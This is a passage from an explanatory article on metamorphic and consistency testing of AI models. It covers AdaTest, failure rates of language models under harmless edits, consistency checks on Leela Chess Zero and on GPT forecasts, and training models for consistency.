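2. The program puts about seven of these tests into a prompt, and GPT-3 writes 25 to 150 similar ones.
3. The program runs the new tests on the model and ranks them by how badly it fails.
4. The tester reads the top few, rejects any with a wrong expectation, and sorts the rest into topics.
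5. The accepted tests go into the next prompt, so later suggestions move closer to failures.
6. After finding enough failures, the developer fine-tunes the model on the tests (that is, continues its training) and then tests it again.

In one session, the search began with "This is not good", which the model gave a probability of 0 of being positive. Three suggestions later, the search reached "I didn't think the eggs were very good", which the model gave a probability of 0.94.

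The fourth step removes false failures. For example, the tester rejected GPT-3's suggestion that "I am tired of being silenced" should not count as negative. People can't always decide, and a later version of the tool, described in *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023), added a "Not sure" option.

Ten experts found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList. In another study, 24 people without technical training looked for harmless political statements that a filter labelled as toxic, and found about ten times as many with AdaTest as by typing their own. But when they wrote on behalf of people with opposing politics, raters from that group confirmed their tests only half as often, so the expected answer can depend on who decides it.

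### Did the repairs cause new failures?

Fine-tuning a model to fix its failures caused new ones at first. In one case, the developers fine-tuned a sentiment model on neutral statements about immigration that it had wrongly labelled negative. The model then labelled strong opinions as neutral too, including "I oppose the Muslim ban". Another round of testing exposed the new failure, and further training corrected it.

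Ribeiro and Lundberg measured such side effects on two tasks, sentiment analysis and deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. They counted a topic as failing if the model got more than 20% of that topic's CheckList tests wrong. The original models failed on 11 of 39 sentiment topics and 22 of 53 question topics. For each topic they wanted to repair, they fine-tuned the model on either 50 template sentences or a similar number of tests from several rounds of AdaTest. In both cases, they mixed in an equal amount of the original training data.

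Training on template sentences often repaired one topic and broke others. Training on tests from AdaTest almost always improved the model without breaking a topic, and in one comparison it repaired 11 question topics and broke none. Tests from only the first round of AdaTest also tended to break other topics, so repeating the loop helped. A topic whose failure rate rose from 5% to 19% would not count as broken, though the researchers report that the methods compared the same way with a threshold of 10%.

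The table shows accuracy after training on six topics. PAWS and DynaSent are difficult collections from outside the original data.

| Data added | Questions, ordinary test | Questions, PAWS | Sentiment, ordinary test | Sentiment, DynaSent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 44.4% | 76.8% | 62.0% |
| Template sentences | 91.0% | 32.9% | 76.3% | 63.0% |
| AdaTest | 91.1% | 53.8% | 75.8% | 67.0% |

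AdaTest improved accuracy on both outside collections but lowered it by about one percentage point on the ordinary tests. An accuracy of 53.8% is still poor for a yes-or-no question.

Developers at a company obtained a similar gain with a model they were building to find tasks in emails and meeting notes. They had already tested it with CheckList and added training data from GPT-3. One of them then spent about three hours repairing it with AdaTest. The model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from about 66% to 77% on two newly labelled collections.

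### Tests of general-purpose language models

Unlike the sentiment services, which each did one task, a modern language model does many tasks from written instructions. To test such models, Cho and colleagues collected 191 metamorphic relations from 44 papers and applied 36 of them to GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2. In about 560,000 tests, the average failure rate was 18%. GPT-4 had the lowest rate, at 14%. The rate varied more by task than by model, ranging from 12% for answering questions about a passage to 32% for identifying how two people or things are related. For individual metamorphic relations, it ranged from 0% to 80%.

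Many of these failures were false. The researchers examined three violations for each combination of model, task and relation, 967 in total (the paper also gives 937), and judged 62% to be real. Applying that share to the 18% gives a real failure rate of about 11%. This is a rough estimate because the sample gave rare and common violations equal weight. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the tool used in the study, reports that the share of false failures ranges from 0% to 70% depending on the test.

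The most common cause of false failures was a bad edit. In a question about Chile, one edit misspelled "capital" as "apitpul", which few people would recognise. Other false failures came from comparing the outputs. Two free-text answers can mean the same thing in different words, so the program compared their embeddings and treated the answers as different if the similarity was below 0.8. It sometimes treated two answers that both meant "unknown" as different, which accounted for 31% of the false failures in question answering.

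Language models can also give different answers to the same input. Cho and colleagues repeated every failed test nine times. Only 28% of these tests failed in all ten runs, counting the first, and 62% failed in at least six. They conclude that randomness is not a major concern, but a single failed test is weak evidence about how the model handles that input. A tester can run the unedited text several times to measure how often the answer changes by chance.

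Evidence on newer models is narrower. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026) tested whether GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B could tell if a programmer had restructured code correctly. Both models performed about as well after the researchers made harmless edits to the code, such as adding a comment or an unrelated variable. For GPT-5.4, adding comments caused no errors, while adding local variables caused the most.

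Code suits this kind of test because a comment can't change what a program does, so editing comments can't produce a false failure. Several cases that were difficult for the models remained difficult after the edits. The paper also warns that models with stable answers may still have seen the benchmark during training.

### Checking a chess program that no person can beat

Metamorphic relations become more important when even experts can't label the input. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) studied Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays better than any human. The program gives each position a value from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). No person can say whether 0.3 is the right value, but a beginner can see that some positions must have equal values. For example, if a board has no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating or mirroring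 it makes no difference to the game.

The table shows how often Leela's values for equivalent positions differed by more than a given amount.

| Rule | Positions | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or mirror a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Play the move that Leela recommends | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
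| Exchange White and Black | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Leela had more chances to break the first rule, because the researchers compared several versions of each board and kept the largest difference. They also generated those boards at random, since positions without pawns are rare in master games. The rates therefore don't show how often Leela misjudges a position in play. But in one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a blunder, then lowered the chance to 0% once Black had played it.

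Eight times as much search per position reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. A genetic search for positions found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling did.

### Forecasts that contradict each other

Fluri and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to forecast events. If a model gives an event a probability of 50% and its negation 70%, the two add up to 120% instead of 100%, so at least one is wrong whether or not the event happens. The table gives the share of strong violations, those above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

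| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Running totals never fall, and record times never rise | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| P(A given B) · P(B) = P(B given A) · P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The last row uses a stricter measure than the first. The researchers took the square root of the difference between the two sides, so a gap of 0.04 reaches the limit of 0.2. Randomness explained few of the violations. Asking the same question four times without rewording it produced less than 20% as many strong violations as rewording it did.

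The same approach works for decisions about people. A longer criminal record should never help a suspect get bail, whatever the right decision is. For 78 of 1,560 suspects, GPT-3.5-turbo refused bail and then granted it when the researchers made the record worse.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended the method to ten rules with a common measure. They treat forecasts as prices and calculate the profit that a bettor could guarantee by betting against them. If a model gives an event the probability p and its negation q, the violation is:

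−2 · ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

For p = 0.5 and q = 0.6, the violation is about 0.01, the threshold above which a violation counts as a failure. The forecasts 0.89 and 0.01 also add up to a total that is 0.1 away from 1, but their violation is 0.057, because errors near 0 or 1 cost a forecaster who takes bets more money.

On questions from forecasting websites, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini exceeded the limit for 58% of negation pairs and 56% of reworded pairs. This limit is much stricter than the one Fluri and colleagues used, so these rates don't mean that o1-mini was less consistent than GPT-4.

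### Why a violation proves more than a pass

Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.7. If the correct probability is p, the two errors are |0.5 − p| and |0.7 − (1 − p)|. They add up to at least 0.2 for every value of p, so at least one forecast is wrong by 0.1 or more, though the test can't show which one.

A pass gives no such guarantee. A forecaster that always answered 50% would satisfy seven of the ten rules that Paleka and colleagues used, just as a program that always returned 0 satisfied the sine relation. The forecaster would break the rule P(A) · P(B given A) = P(A and B), because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

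Cho and colleagues measured how often consistent answers are wrong, using datasets with known labels. In about 27% of tests, the model satisfied the metamorphic relation although its original answer was wrong. In another 10%, the original answer was wrong and the relation failed. The tests therefore flagged only about a quarter of the wrong answers. The true share may be somewhat higher, because some answers counted as wrong were valid alternatives to the label. In a further 11% of tests, the relation failed although the original answer was right. Apart from false failures, these were errors on the edited text that checking the original answers against the labels would have missed.

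Consistency can still be statistical evidence of accuracy. Paleka and colleagues compared several forecasters on questions whose outcomes were already known. Violations of the rule for P(A and B) correlated with forecasting error at 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions from news articles. For the negation rule, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so passing that test is weak evidence of accuracy. These correlations come from few forecasters and may partly reflect that stronger models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate.

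### Training for consistency

A violation gives a developer little guidance on what to repair. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) notes that a developer can change the prompt or filter the outputs, but that the cause may lie in billions of parameters trained on data the developer never saw. An alternative is to train or instruct the model to obey the rule.

Making a model more consistent on one rule often fails to make it more consistent on others. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to write down the opposite question and answer both, strong violations of the negation rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but violations under rewording rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to remove contradictions between related questions. This made the forecasts more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but did not reliably improve their accuracy or their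 consistency on other rules.

Training a model to forecast had mixed effects too. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) used the betting measure to compare Qwen3-8B before and after such training. The average violation fell by 15% overall and by 33% for reworded questions, but rose by 46% for negation.

Rewarding consistency alone can teach a model to give the same answer to everything, as with the penalty for rotated pictures. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) therefore penalises both wrong answers and different answers to paraphrases of the same question when training on yes-or-no questions about medical images. The penalty for wrong answers requires correct labels, so it can't be used when nobody knows the answer.

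Without labels, training can remove a contradiction by changing the wrong side. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trains a model so that the rules it states match its behaviour. If the model states that it refuses a type of request but then complies, training can either make it refuse or relax the stated rule. Both changes make the model consistent, so a person has to decide which is acceptable.

When a model fails a negation test, we may know that its answer is wrong without knowing the right one. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) compares training methods, including one that raises the probability of an alternative answer, which someone must supply, and one that only lowers the probability of the original answer.

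Repairs may also be limited to the situations in the training data. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) studies models that judge a scenario against several rules at once. Fine-tuning them on consistent examples was expensive and tended to generalise poorly to new scenarios. The paper instead uses reinforcement learning, with a higher reward when the combined verdict matches the one implied by the original model's separate verdicts on each rule. Those separate verdicts can be wrong, so a developer would still need people to judge some scenarios to check whether the model had become more accurate.
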